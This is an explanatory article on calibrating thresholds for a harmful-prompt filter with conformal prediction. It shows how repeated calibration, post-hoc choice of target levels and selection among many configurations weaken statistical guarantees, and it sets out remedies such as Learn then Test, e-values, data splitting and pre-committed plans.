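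The overlap shows that the difference between the copies could easily be chance, but a company exploits chance differences when it publishes the best of many scores. LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes gradually reduce the effect of the initial luck. If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrive. Selection on a leaderboard can also find a model that really is better. But in the running example all 20 thresholds use the same score, so selection only makes the filter more lenient and doesn't improve it.

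Similar versions of a model also give a company fewer chances to get lucky than the same number of independent versions would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together. Overlapping calibration sets reduce the gain from repeated recalibration for the same reason. Outsiders seldom know the number of versions or the correlation between them, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there could be, under different assumptions, before a published lead loses statistical support. On another leaderboard, they found that 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model lacked statistical support even if each company had submitted only one version.

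### Making redraws give the same threshold

Papamichalis and colleagues propose a way to leave the developer few thresholds to choose from. Before anyone draws calibration data, the parties fix a grid of evenly spaced thresholds and shift it by a random amount, using an agreed seed. The developer then calibrates as usual and rounds the result to the next grid point on the cautious side, which for the filter means rounding down. A single calibration keeps its marginal guarantee because this rounding can only reduce the miss rate.

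Two calibrations now give the same threshold unless a grid point lies between their unrounded values. If those values are d apart and the grid spacing β is larger than d, the random shift puts a grid point between them with probability d/β, so a wider grid makes disagreement rarer. The parties choose the spacing so that two calibrations disagree with probability at most ρ, on average over the random shift. They must commit to the seed in advance, or the developer could try different seeds instead of different calibration sets.

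If a developer calibrates M times, each of the M − 1 later thresholds differs from the first with probability at most ρ, so the chance that any of them differs is at most (M − 1)ρ. For 20 calibrations and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 19%. For ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

In the best-of-20 experiment with ρ = 0.01, the calibrations produced more than one threshold in only 1.3% of trials. Coverage was 97.93% with selection and 97.97% without it. With ρ = 0.1, the calibrations produced more than one threshold in 30.7% of trials, and selection reduced coverage from 92.4% to 91.7%. Coverage stayed above the 90% target even with selection, because rounding had raised it by more than selection lowered it.

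The same bound also limits the loss of coverage. For 20 calibrations and ρ = 0.01, it guarantees expected coverage of at least 71% (90% − 19%). Ordinary calibration had 89.2% coverage under the same selection, so this guarantee is of little use here. The method helps mainly because the redraws usually give identical thresholds.

The extra caution makes prediction sets larger. Papamichalis and colleagues measured the increase at a 90% coverage target for image classifiers and for small language models, whose prediction sets list possible next tokens (words or parts of words).

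| Task | Calibration examples | Average set size, ordinary method | Average set size, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 4.32 | 5.05 |
| Next token, GPT-2 | 5,000 | 353 | 546 |
| Next token, Llama-3.2-1B | 5,000 | 83.7 | 132.8 |
| Next token, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,000 | 96.8 | 1,165 |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 800 | 1.08 | 3.65 |

Qwen's sets grew twelvefold because its vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens includes many unlikely ones, and a small rise in coverage added over a thousand of them. A score that penalises long lists avoided this and gave sets of 53 tokens on average. On ImageNet, reducing ρ to 0.01 increased the average set to 13.2 labels. With only 120 to 200 patients per hospital, sets for a heart-disease classifier contained on average 1.7 to 1.9 of the two possible labels, so they gave doctors almost no information.

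The running example doesn't have enough data for this method either. Measured in miss rate, the spacing Papamichalis and colleagues use is √(2 × alpha × (1 − alpha) / n) / ρ. With 1,000 prompts and ρ = 0.1, that is 13.4 percentage points, which is wider than the 10% target itself. If harmful prompts' scores were spread evenly, the rounded threshold would fall below all of them about a quarter of the time, and the average miss rate would be under 4%.

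A better rounding rule can't avoid most of this added caution. Papamichalis and colleagues prove that any method whose thresholds agree this reliably for every continuous score distribution must, in the worst case, add caution of order √(alpha × (1 − alpha) / n) / ρ.

If the developer admits to making 20 draws, a simpler correction is to use roughly the 83rd smallest score each time. The highest of the 20 thresholds then has an average miss rate of about 10%. This correction blocks far fewer harmless prompts than the rounding method. It works only if the developer reports the number of draws truthfully, which is a reason to keep a log of attempts. Combining all 20,000 prompts into one calibration set would be better still.

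### Repeating a test until it passes

A regulator or a company's own safety team may want to test a threshold that the developer has already chosen. In the running example, they could run 1,000 fresh harmful prompts through the filter and approve the threshold if at most 84 get through. A threshold with a true miss rate of 10% would pass with probability 4.85%, and one with a higher miss rate would pass less often, so the test meets a failure probability of delta = 0.05.

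Now suppose the threshold fails and the developer requests another test with new prompts. If each test has probability delta of wrongly passing an unsafe threshold, the chance of at least one pass in M independent tests is:

1 − (1 − delta)^M

With delta = 0.05 and 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. For the test with a limit of 84 misses, it is 63%, because each test's chance of a false pass is slightly below 5%. A certificate that shows only the successful test looks just like one from a developer who passed the first time.

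The 64% applies to thresholds that are only slightly unsafe. A threshold with a true miss rate of 11% has about a 0.4% chance of passing one test and about an 8% chance of passing at least one of 20. At a true miss rate of 12%, the chance of passing at least one of 20 is well under 1%. Repeated testing greatly weakens the guarantee that the miss rate is below 10%, but it is unlikely to get a very bad filter approved.

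If the developer and the team agree in advance on a maximum of 20 tests, each test can use a failure probability of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. This keeps the total chance of approving an unsafe threshold to at most 5%. However, a threshold then passes only if 73 prompts or fewer get through. A good threshold with a true miss rate of 8% would pass the original test about 70% of the time, but each stricter test only about 23%.

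Adding data to a failed test causes the same problem, even though the developer throws nothing away. Suppose the threshold fails on 1,000 prompts, so the developer adds 1,000 more and retests the threshold on all 2,000, using the correct 5% cut-off for that sample size. The chance that a threshold with a 10% miss rate passes at least once rises from 5% to about 8%. This is less than the 9.75% chance with two independent tests, because the second test reuses the first 1,000 prompts.

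The developer stops if the early results are lucky and continues if they aren't, so the sample size depends on luck, which the fixed-sample calculation doesn't account for. If the developer could keep adding prompts and checking forever, a threshold with a miss rate of exactly 10% would be certain to pass eventually, because the running count of misses would at some point fall below the cut-off.

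E-values make it safe to check repeatedly. Start with a value of 1 and update it after each harmful prompt. If the filter catches the prompt, multiply the value by 0.93/0.90. If the filter misses it, multiply by 0.07/0.10. When the true miss rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is:

0.90 × (0.93/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.07/0.10) = 1

The expected multiplier is below 1 for any higher miss rate, so the running product is an e-value for the hypothesis that the filter is unsafe.

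This works because of Ville's inequality, which Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) explain in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*. If a non-negative running product starts at 1 and each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 given everything so far, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. The developer can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of approving an unsafe threshold. A filter with a true miss rate of 7% would need about 540 prompts on average. The guarantee covers only one run, so a developer who starts again from 1 after a bad run adds another chance, of up to 5%, of approving an unsafe threshold.

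The multipliers in this example suit filters whose miss rate is around 7%. If the true miss rate is 8.5%, the product tends to shrink slightly and may never reach 20. Multipliers based on 8.5% would work, but the test would then need about 2,300 prompts.

Gauthier and colleagues use the same inequality for prediction sets on data that arrive in batches, such as patients from one hospital after another. They want every set in the sequence to contain the right answer with high probability, however many batches arrive. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this, because each new batch adds another chance of error. They tested the method on handwriting from 50 people with a target of 85% and measured 94% coverage, but some sets contained all 62 possible characters.

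### Choosing the target level afterwards

The developer might instead calibrate once but choose alpha after seeing the thresholds. In the running example, a 10% target may block too many harmless prompts, so the developer looks at the thresholds for 11%, 12% and so on, then announces the one that seems most useful. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this with p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. The paper also describes a sympathetic case, in which a doctor may prefer three possible diagnoses with 98% coverage to seven with 99%.

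The conformal guarantee holds for any alpha the developer fixes in advance, but it may not hold for one chosen from the results. Suppose the developer will accept any alpha from 10% to 15% and picks the point where a small increase in alpha moves the threshold furthest. A large jump means that no calibration prompts happened to score between the old and new thresholds, although some future prompts will. If scores are spread evenly, the average gap between neighbouring calibration scores contains 0.1% of harmful prompts, but the largest of 50 such gaps contains about 0.45%. The true miss rate is then about a third of a percentage point higher than promised.

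That is a small loss compared with 20 redraws. But the developer may have chosen alpha in some less obvious way, and a guarantee has to allow for every possible choice. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) solves this by bounding the error rate for all values of alpha between 0 and 1 at once. With probability at least 1 − delta over the calibration set, the true miss rate is at most alpha for every one of them. The developer can then look at all the thresholds and choose any of them for any reason.

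Their method draws a band around the observed distribution of calibration scores that contains the whole true distribution with probability at least 1 − delta. The simplest version adds the same margin everywhere:

margin = √(log(2/delta) / (2n))

With 1,000 prompts and delta = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The 100th smallest score has 99 calibration prompts below it, or 9.9%, so the developer can promise a miss rate of at most 14.2% at that threshold. To promise a miss rate of at most 10%, the developer must use the 58th smallest score. If the developer had fixed alpha at 10% in advance, they could have used the 85th with the same delta.

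This guarantee requires independent draws and covers only one calibration set. A developer who draws 20 sets and picks the best result gives the band 20 chances to fail. If only some values of alpha are acceptable, the developer can state that range in advance and require the guarantee only there, which is easier to meet.

The e-value method of Gauthier and colleagues allows an even freer choice, because alpha can also depend on the new input. It needs a non-negative number for each harmful prompt that gets larger as the prompt looks more harmless, such as one minus a harm score between 0 and 1. The e-value is:

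E = the new prompt's number / the average number for all 1,001 prompts

If each prompt were treated as the new one in turn, the 1,001 ratios would average exactly 1. Under exchangeability, the new prompt is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected value of E is 1. The filter lets a prompt through when E is at least 1/alpha. For a fixed alpha, a harmful prompt gets through with probability at most alpha.

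Now suppose the developer chooses alpha after seeing the data. Count each miss as 1/alpha and each catch as zero. A miss happens only when E is at least 1/alpha, so this count never exceeds E, and its expected value is therefore at most 1. This gives the exact guarantee:

expected value of (miss probability given the chosen alpha / chosen alpha) ≤ 1

The guarantee limits the average ratio of the true error rate to the promised rate, but doesn't limit the error rate for each promise separately. For example, a developer might promise that a filter's miss rate is at most 5% half the time and at most 20% the other half, when the true rate is 8% in both cases. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average exactly 1, so the guarantee holds even though the true miss rate exceeds the promised 5%.

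The overall miss rate can also exceed the average promised rate. Suppose the developer promises 5% half the time and 20% the other half, and the miss rate is zero in the first case and 40% in the second. The ratios of miss rate to promised rate are 0 and 2, so they again average 1, but the overall miss rate is 20% and the average promised rate is only 12.5%. Gauthier and colleagues give a simpler result, that the overall error rate is at most about the average alpha, but this is an approximation for when the chosen alpha varies little. It held in their experiment with 2,000 calibration images of handwritten characters, where they chose alpha for each new image so that the prediction set contained at most three or five labels.

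Gauthier and colleagues note that, for a fixed alpha, e-values generally give slightly larger prediction sets than ordinary conformal methods. For a filter, the effect can be much larger. With alpha = 10%, a prompt gets through only if its number is at least about ten times the calibration average. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.2, no prompt can reach that level, so the filter blocks everything. If they follow an exponential distribution, the filter misses only about 0.004% of harmful prompts but probably blocks many harmless ones. A different way of calculating the numbers could help, but the developer must choose it before seeing the calibration set.

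Picking the best of several calibration sets is unsafe even with e-values. If a developer has 20 sets and computes an e-value for a new prompt from each, the largest of the 20 can have an expected value well above 1. The average of the 20 is still an e-value, so the developer can use that instead.

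## What happens when many configurations share one calibration set?

Developers rarely have just one filter to calibrate. Several model versions, a few wordings of the instructions for each and a range of thresholds can together make dozens or hundreds of configurations. Labelled harmful prompts are scarce, so the obvious approach is to test every configuration on the same 1,000 prompts and deploy the one that does best. Unlike redrawing the calibration set, this can be justified, because some configurations really are better than others. But the chosen configuration's measured miss rate will usually be lower than its true miss rate.

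### Why the safest-looking configuration is partly the luckiest

Suppose a developer tries 100 configurations, and all of them have a true miss rate of 11%, which is over the 10% target. On 1,000 prompts, each measured rate varies around 11% with a standard deviation of √(0.11 × 0.89 / 1,000), or 0.99 percentage points. If the configurations make their errors independently of each other, the lowest of the 100 measured rates is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean:

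11% − 2.51 × 0.99 points ≈ 8.5%

The developer would report 8.5% and deploy a filter that misses 11%. About 17 of the 100 configurations would appear to meet the target.

Real configurations don't err independently. Two wordings of the same instructions will mostly miss the same prompts, so their measured rates rise and fall together. If every pair of measured rates has correlation ρ, the gap between the true rate and the lowest measured rate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The lowest measured rate is then about 9.2% when ρ is 0.5 and 10.2% when it is 0.9. An unusually easy calibration set still lowers all 100 measured rates, but by the same amount, so choosing among the configurations adds little to the error.

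Configurations also differ in quality, so the search can find one that is better than average. Suppose the true miss rates are spread around 11% with a standard deviation of one point, about the same as the sampling error. If the errors are independent, the best-looking configuration has, on average, a measured miss rate of about 7.5% and a true rate of about 9.2%. The developer has found a filter nearly two points better than average, but about half of its apparent advantage of three and a half points is luck.

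Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured this effect on two language models solving school mathematics problems. They compared configurations, or "recipes", that differed in prompt, sampling temperature, number of sampled answers and the rule for combining them. They repeatedly drew 150 problems at random, picked the recipe with the fewest errors and calculated an ordinary upper confidence limit for its error rate. Such a limit should be too low 5% of the time. For recipes fixed in advance, the limit was below the error rate on the remaining problems in 4.2% to 6.8% of draws on average. For the best of 25 or 27 recipes, it was too low in about 22% of draws. When the recipes differed only in the number of sampled answers, the figure was between 8% and 9%.

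### Testing every configuration

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing a configuration as testing many hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis is that a particular configuration's true miss rate is above 10%. The developer counts each configuration's misses on the calibration prompts and computes a p-value, which is small if an unsafe configuration would be unlikely to have so few misses. The developer then certifies the configurations with small enough p-values.

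Testing many configurations raises the chance of a false pass, just as repeating one test until it passes does, so the p-value cut-off has to account for the number of tests. With 50 independent tests that each have a 1% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 39.5% (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*). Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, and Learn then Test keeps it at or below the failure probability delta. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which sets the cut-off at delta divided by the number of tests. With delta = 0.05 and 100 configurations, a configuration passes only if its p-value is at most 0.0005.

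One way to get a p-value is Hoeffding's bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. If a configuration's measured miss rate m is below alpha, its p-value is e^(−2n(alpha − m)²). With M configurations, the Bonferroni correction requires this to be at most delta/M, so a configuration passes if:

m ≤ alpha − √(log(M/delta) / (2n))

With 1,000 prompts, a target of 10% and delta = 0.05, a configuration must show at most 6.1% misses if it is tested alone, and at most 3.8% if it is one of 100 configurations.

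That requirement is strict, but much of the strictness comes from Hoeffding's bound, which doesn't use the fact that each prompt is either caught or missed. The exact binomial calculation, which gave the earlier limit of 84 misses for a single test, is much less strict.

| Configurations tested | Misses allowed in 1,000, Hoeffding | Misses allowed in 1,000, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 84 |
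| 10 | 48 | 75 |
| 100 | 38 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 64 |

When 100 configurations share the calibration set, a good one with a true miss rate of 6% has about a 90% chance of passing the exact test, but about a 0.1% chance of passing with Hoeffding's bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine two sharper bounds into one that also works for losses between 0 and 1, and it would allow 67 misses here.

With probability at least 1 − delta, every configuration on the certified list meets the target, so the developer can deploy any of them for any reason. They can even use the calibration data again, for example to choose the configuration that looks most useful. If no configuration passes the tests, the method certifies nothing.

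No method can avoid the correction entirely. Li and Long prove this with a set of M recipes that all have a true error rate of 50% and make independent errors. With some fixed probability, the best recipe's observed error rate falls below 50% by order √(log M / n), so a certificate that stays valid after selection has to allow for a gap of that size. But log M grows slowly. In their method, going from 4 recipes to 24 increases the number of examples needed by only 7% to 11%.

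The method also lets the developer check the results after every example and stop at any time, which loosens the certified bound more than the number of recipes does. With 27 recipes and 250 problems, it certified that the chosen recipe's error rate was at most 19.8%. That recipe's error rate on other problems was 7.2%.

A certificate of this kind also doesn't prove that the chosen configuration is the best. One model in the study made fewer errors when it combined nine sampled answers than when it gave only one. A problem-by-problem comparison of the two configurations established this after 935 problems, but Li and Long estimate that the two separate certificates would have overlapped until about 21,000 problems.

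### Cheaper orders of testing

The Bonferroni correction treats all configurations alike, but developers usually know beforehand which are more cautious. In fixed-sequence testing, they order the configurations from most to least likely to pass and test each one at the full delta of 0.05. They stop at the first failure and certify everything before it.

The developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. Certifying any unsafe configuration requires the first unsafe one in the order to pass its test, which happens with probability at most 0.05. In the running example, the natural order for a single model is from the lowest threshold, which blocks the most, to the highest. If the thresholds are the calibration scores, the last one to pass is the 85th smallest, the same as under the high-probability rule described earlier.

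With several models, the developer can run a separate sequence for each and divide delta among them. Suppose the 100 configurations consist of five model versions with 20 thresholds each. Each version's sequence gets a delta of 0.01, and a configuration passes with up to 78 misses, compared with 69 under the Bonferroni correction. But a sequence ends at its first failure, so if the developer mistakenly puts a poor configuration first, the method certifies nothing in that sequence, however good the rest are.

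The developer can also divide delta unequally. Suppose the developer already has a favourite among the 100 configurations and gives it half of the 0.05, leaving the other 99 to share the rest. The favourite then passes with up to 81 misses and the others with up to 68, one fewer than under an equal split. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a more flexible scheme, in which the developer draws a graph linking similar configurations. When one passes, its share of delta goes to its neighbours, which makes them easier to certify. Fixed-sequence testing is a special case in which the graph is a single line.

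Pareto testing helps when developers care about several things at once, such as the miss rate and the number of harmless prompts blocked. A configuration is on the Pareto frontier if no other configuration is at least as good in every respect and better in one. As Farzaneh and Simeone explain, the method tests only the configurations that appear to be on the frontier, in a fixed sequence. The developer has to set aside some labelled prompts to estimate the frontier and choose the order, but uses none of delta on configurations that were never worth deploying.

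All these methods require the developer to fix several things before seeing the calibration results: the full list of configurations, alpha, delta, the kind of p-value and the order of the tests or the division of delta. Suppose a developer instead tests 100 configurations on the calibration set, sorts them from fewest misses to most and presents that order as a fixed sequence. The first test then applies to the configuration with the fewest misses, with no correction for selecting it from 100. If the configurations err independently and all have true miss rates just above 10%, the probability that at least one passes is over 99%. If their true rates are 11%, it is still about a third.

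Shortening the list has a similar effect. A developer who tries 1,000 configurations, drops the 900 worst and corrects for the remaining 100 allows 69 misses when the limit should be 64. The final report would look the same as one from a developer who tried only 100.

Li and Long point out a less obvious way to add configurations. In their experiments, a program called a parser extracts the final answer from each model's text. Changing the parser after seeing the results creates a configuration that was not on the original list and needs a new test on fresh data. They recommend keeping the models' raw output as well as the extracted answers, because such a change could otherwise go unnoticed. The same applies to a filter's scoring code.

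### Choosing the model with the smallest prediction sets

When a developer calibrates each model version separately, the rank rule sets each version's threshold at its own 100th smallest score. Every version therefore misses 99 of the 1,000 calibration prompts, or slightly fewer if scores tie, so selection can't be detected from the miss rates. The developer instead keeps the most useful version, the one that blocks the fewest harmless prompts. This favours versions whose thresholds came out too high by chance, and those versions miss too many new harmful prompts.

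Research on this problem mostly concerns prediction sets, where the equivalent practice is to keep the model with the smallest sets. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026) explain in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* why this breaks the guarantee. The rank argument needs the new case to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, but the model was chosen using only the calibration cases. The chosen model happened to fit those cases unusually well, and there is no reason for it to fit the new case equally well.

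Yang and Kuchibhotla bound how much coverage can fall when many configurations share one calibration set. For 100 models and 1,000 independent calibration examples, it could fall by up to about six percentage points. Because the bound allows for the worst case, correcting for it makes prediction sets much too large. With 100 calibration examples, the corrected sets were infinitely wide even for two models.

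Their method, ModSel-CP, includes the new case when choosing the model. For each possible answer, it assumes that the answer is right and adds the new case to the calibration set with that answer. It then chooses the best model using all the cases, and keeps the answer if it fits well enough under that model. The new case now has the same influence on the choice as every calibration case, so exchangeability holds again and coverage is at least 90%. ModSel-CP is a form of full conformal prediction, which usually requires a lot of computation because the model has to be retrained for each possible answer. Here the method only has to choose between models that are already trained.

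Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 300 inputs, using 100 calibration examples and a coverage target of 90%. Each candidate model used a random tenth of the inputs. The following figures come from one of their four simulations. Widths are relative to the best single model, and "half and half" means choosing the model on one half of the calibration set and calibrating it on the other.

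| Candidate models | Coverage, no correction | Coverage, ModSel-CP | Width, no correction | Width, ModSel-CP | Width, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3% | 89.6% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 85.0% | 90.1% | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 82.9% | 90.4% | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 1,600 | 81.5% | 89.9% | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Most of the coverage loss comes from the first 50 models, and more calibration data reduces it. With 200 models, uncorrected coverage was 80.0% with 50 calibration examples and 87.9% with 600. The loss was also smaller on real protein-structure data, with 400 similar candidate models and 500 calibration examples. Uncorrected coverage there was 88.1%, and ModSel-CP raised it to 89.9% with intervals about 5% wider.

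ModSel-CP's corrected sets can become large when several models are almost equally good but make very different predictions, because the sets have to include answers from every model that might have been selected. The method would also be awkward to use in the running example, because the filter would have to add each incoming prompt to the calibration set, choose a model version again and then decide whether to block. It would therefore need scores from every version that could still be selected. The guarantee is only marginal, while Learn then Test gives a high-probability guarantee about one fixed configuration.

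### Choosing a different model for each case

A system could also choose a model separately for each input, for instance by always using whichever model gives the smallest prediction set. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei et al., 2025) gives an example with ten models where this fails completely. For each input, one model, chosen at random, gives an empty set, and the other nine give a set that contains every possible answer. Each model on its own is right 90% of the time, but the system always picks the empty set, so it is always wrong.

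Their remedy is to choose the model partly at random and limit how strongly the choice can favour small sets. The developer first fixes a probability for each model, say 10% for each of the ten. For each input, the system may raise a model's probability to at most c times its fixed value. The system's error rate is then at most c times that of the individual models. With c = 2, no model has more than a 20% chance of being chosen, and the developer has to calibrate each model to a 5% error rate to keep the overall rate at 10%. With c = 10, the system can always take the smallest set, but each model needs an error rate of 1%, which is the Bonferroni correction again.

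This method works best when different models are good at different inputs. Hegazy and colleagues give an example with two models, each accurate on only half of the inputs. At the same coverage, either model alone needed intervals about 30% wider than the combination. When one model was best everywhere, the method gave wider intervals than picking the model that was best on average, because the allowance for selection was larger than necessary.

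The random choice also gives developers a new way to game the guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over that choice, so it no longer applies if a developer reruns the choice until the set is small. A version without randomness takes a weighted vote among the models, but its bound on the error rate is twice as high.

Hegazy and colleagues also propose a rank-based method that avoids the allowance. It splits the calibration set in two and uses the first part to set a rule for choosing a model for each input. It then applies the rule to each case in the second part and ranks the chosen model's score for that case among the same model's scores for the whole second part. The method calibrates on these ranks instead of the scores. Because the second part had no influence on the rule, its cases are still interchangeable with a new one.

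The comparison used three public datasets and one simulation, with each model trained on only one of five clusters of the data so that different models would suit different inputs. The rank-based method and ModSel-CP both had coverage close to the 90% target, and the rank-based method gave the shortest intervals on all four. Training the models on all the data mostly removed this advantage, and in the simulation the rank-based method then did slightly worse than the alternatives. A developer with one clearly superior model therefore gains little from choosing a model separately for each input.

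### Calibrating in stages on the same data

Developers sometimes calibrate thresholds in sequence, with each one determining which cases matter for the next. For example, a developer might add a second filter after the first and calibrate it only on the harmful prompts that the first let through. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studies this kind of problem in a supply chain, where a company sets several stock levels in turn. Each level only has to cope with the demand scenarios that the earlier levels could meet, so the paper calibrates it on those "survivors". The aim is for a new case to get through all the stages with at least a chosen probability.

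The safest design uses a fresh part of the calibration set at each stage. Reusing the same cases saves data but can do harm, depending mainly on whether the score changes between stages.

If all the scores are fixed in advance, the harm is small and easy to avoid. Each threshold equals the score of one calibration case. If every case at or below the threshold survives, that case always survives, an advantage no new case has. Yang and colleagues give an example with 40 calibration cases and two stages that should each let half the cases through. A new case passes both stages with probability 10/41, or 24.4%, instead of the promised 25%. The error can go in either direction and is inversely proportional to the number of calibration cases. Dropping the case that sets the threshold and choosing suitable ranks removes the error entirely.

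Refitting the score between stages can do much more harm. Suppose the developer uses the survivors to improve the score for the next stage and then calibrates on the same survivors. The new score may fit these cases unusually well. In the supply chain, low scores count as successes, so in the worst case every reused case gets a lower score than any new case would. If u of the cases are reused, f are fresh and the threshold is the r-th smallest score, the worst-case probability that a new survivor passes is:

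(r − u) / (f + 1)

With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the ordinary rule sets the threshold at the 901st smallest score. If 500 of the cases are reused, a new case might pass only 80% of the time. If 900 are reused, the guarantee falls to 1%. The developer can compensate for 500 reused cases by using the 951st smallest score, but if all the cases are reused, no finite threshold guarantees 90%. These are worst-case figures, and a score with few adjustable parts would probably fit the reused cases only slightly better than new ones.

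In a simulation with three stages and 1,000 calibration cases, using fresh data at each stage gave a final success rate of 82.0%, against a target of 81.8%. The average cost was 5.5% lower than with a Bonferroni correction, which was too cautious. Reusing the data without dropping the threshold case also came close to the target in this simulation. Fresh data runs out quickly, though. With ten stages and only 300 cases, 32 of 50 runs had at least one stage with too few cases left to set a finite threshold.

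A developer who can fix all the scores in advance should reuse the cases, with the small correction. A developer who needs to refit a score should calibrate the next stage on fresh cases, and can reuse those until the next refit.

### Many predictions from one threshold

A developer can use one calibration set for millions of predictions without breaking the guarantee, as long as they fix the configuration in advance and calibrate once. Nobody is choosing among results, and the marginal guarantee holds for each new harmful prompt separately. Expected values add even when the predictions depend on each other, so the expected number of misses among a million harmful prompts is still at most 100,000.

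However, all the predictions depend on the same calibration draw. For any two new prompts, the correlation between their misses is tiny, 1/1002 in the running example, but over a million prompts it causes nearly all the variation in the share of misses. If the developer drew a new calibration set for every prompt, that share would have a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, instead of 0.95 points with one shared set.

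This variation comes from the calibration set, so collecting more deployment data doesn't reduce it. The developer needs either a larger calibration set or the high-probability guarantee, which allows for an unlucky draw of that set and covers every later prompt from the same source at once.

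## Which data-splitting rules protect the guarantee?

Recalibrating until a threshold looks good, choosing among configurations and refitting a score between stages all break the guarantee in the same way, by letting the prompts that set or test the threshold also influence what the developer deploys. A developer can guard against this by using different prompts for each job and settling the details in advance. That takes more labelled data, and several of the rules work only if someone other than the developer enforces them.

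### Three sets of prompts

The developer collects labelled harmful prompts from the population that the filter will face and divides them into three sets before tuning anything.

1. The engineers use the design set as often as they like, to train models, compare scores and cut a long list of configurations down to a short one. They then freeze the short list.
2. They open the calibration set once and compute the threshold. If several configurations are left, they use Learn then Test or another method that corrects for the number of tests.
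3. Someone else, such as a separate safety team, runs the finished filter on the holdout and reports whether it passes.

Engineers can experiment on the design set, so they don't need to fit the score to the calibration prompts. They can also discard hundreds of poor configurations there without using any of delta. The calibration set can then provide the guarantee because only the filter's final threshold depends on it.

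If the developer has followed the first two steps, the proof doesn't need a holdout. The holdout is there in case the developer redrew the calibration set 20 times, or tried 1,000 configurations and reported 100. If the person who controls the holdout also collects it, the holdout can reveal kinds of prompt that the developer left out, which a random third of the developer's own collection can't do.

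Splitting makes every estimate less precise. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so calibrating on half the prompts increases it by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If the developer in the running example holds out 500 of the 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the miss rate rises from 0.95 to 1.34 percentage points. For the high-probability guarantee with delta = 0.05, the threshold becomes the 39th smallest of 500 scores, and the average miss rate falls from 8.5% to 7.8%, so the filter blocks more harmless prompts.

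Good filters can also fail the test when the holdout is small. A filter with a true miss rate of 8% passes a test on 1,000 prompts about 70% of the time. With 500 prompts, the limit is 38 misses and the same filter passes only about 41% of the time. A developer who has few prompts and no reason to prove anything to outsiders would do better to use them all for design and calibration.

### Keeping related prompts together

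A random split can leave near-copies of the same prompt in all three sets. Suppose the 1,000 calibration prompts come from 50 attack templates, each with 20 variants, and the design set contains other variants of the same templates, so the engineers have already tuned the filter on every template in the calibration set. The 10% target holds for new variants of those templates, but the filter might miss 30% of prompts built from new templates. If half of the harmful prompts in deployment use new templates, the overall miss rate would be 20%.

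The remedy is to keep all prompts from the same template in one set, and likewise all prompts from the same user. Even then, there are fewer independent examples than prompts. If variants of a template all score alike, 1,000 prompts from 50 templates provide about as much information as 50 independent prompts, and the standard deviation of the miss rate is about four percentage points. The simplest valid procedure is to pick one prompt at random from each template and use the 5th smallest of the 50 scores as the threshold. A random prompt from a new template then gets through with probability at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This guarantee gives each template equal weight, however often attackers use it.

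A brain-decoding contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, shows how much people can differ. Kaggle computes a public ranking on one part of the test data during a contest and the final ranking on another, private part. In this contest, the test data came from seven people, and the organisers split it by person. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, list the contest among those with unusually large gaps between public and private scores and suggest that this split caused the gap. Mixing everyone's recordings at random would probably have hidden the gap, even though a brain decoder has to work on new people.

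### What to fix in advance

Separate data sets don't help much if the developer can still change the rules after seeing the results. The developer has to settle at least the following in the plan before anyone opens the calibration set.

| Fixed in advance | What the developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Population and sampling method | Leave out hard prompts or dilute them with easy ones |
| Labelling instructions and labellers | Switch to a more lenient judge |
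| Alpha | Announce whichever target gives a convenient threshold |
| Delta | Relax the test after a narrow failure |
| Candidate list and order of tests | Drop the failures, or test the best-looking configuration first |
| Random seed | Try seeds until one gives a high threshold |
| Stopping rule | Add prompts after a failure and stop after a success |

Farzaneh and Simeone take the candidate list as given. A developer can produce it by running any search method on the design set.

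### Commitments and logs

A developer can prove that a plan existed by a certain date without publishing it. The developer puts the plan, the model's weights and the scoring code into one file, adds a long random number and applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns the file into a short string called a digest. The developer publishes the digest and reveals the file later, so anyone can then recompute the digest and check that it matches. If the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest, so a match proves that the plan hasn't changed. The random number stops outsiders from discovering the plan by hashing every plausible version, which would be easy if alpha were the only unknown.

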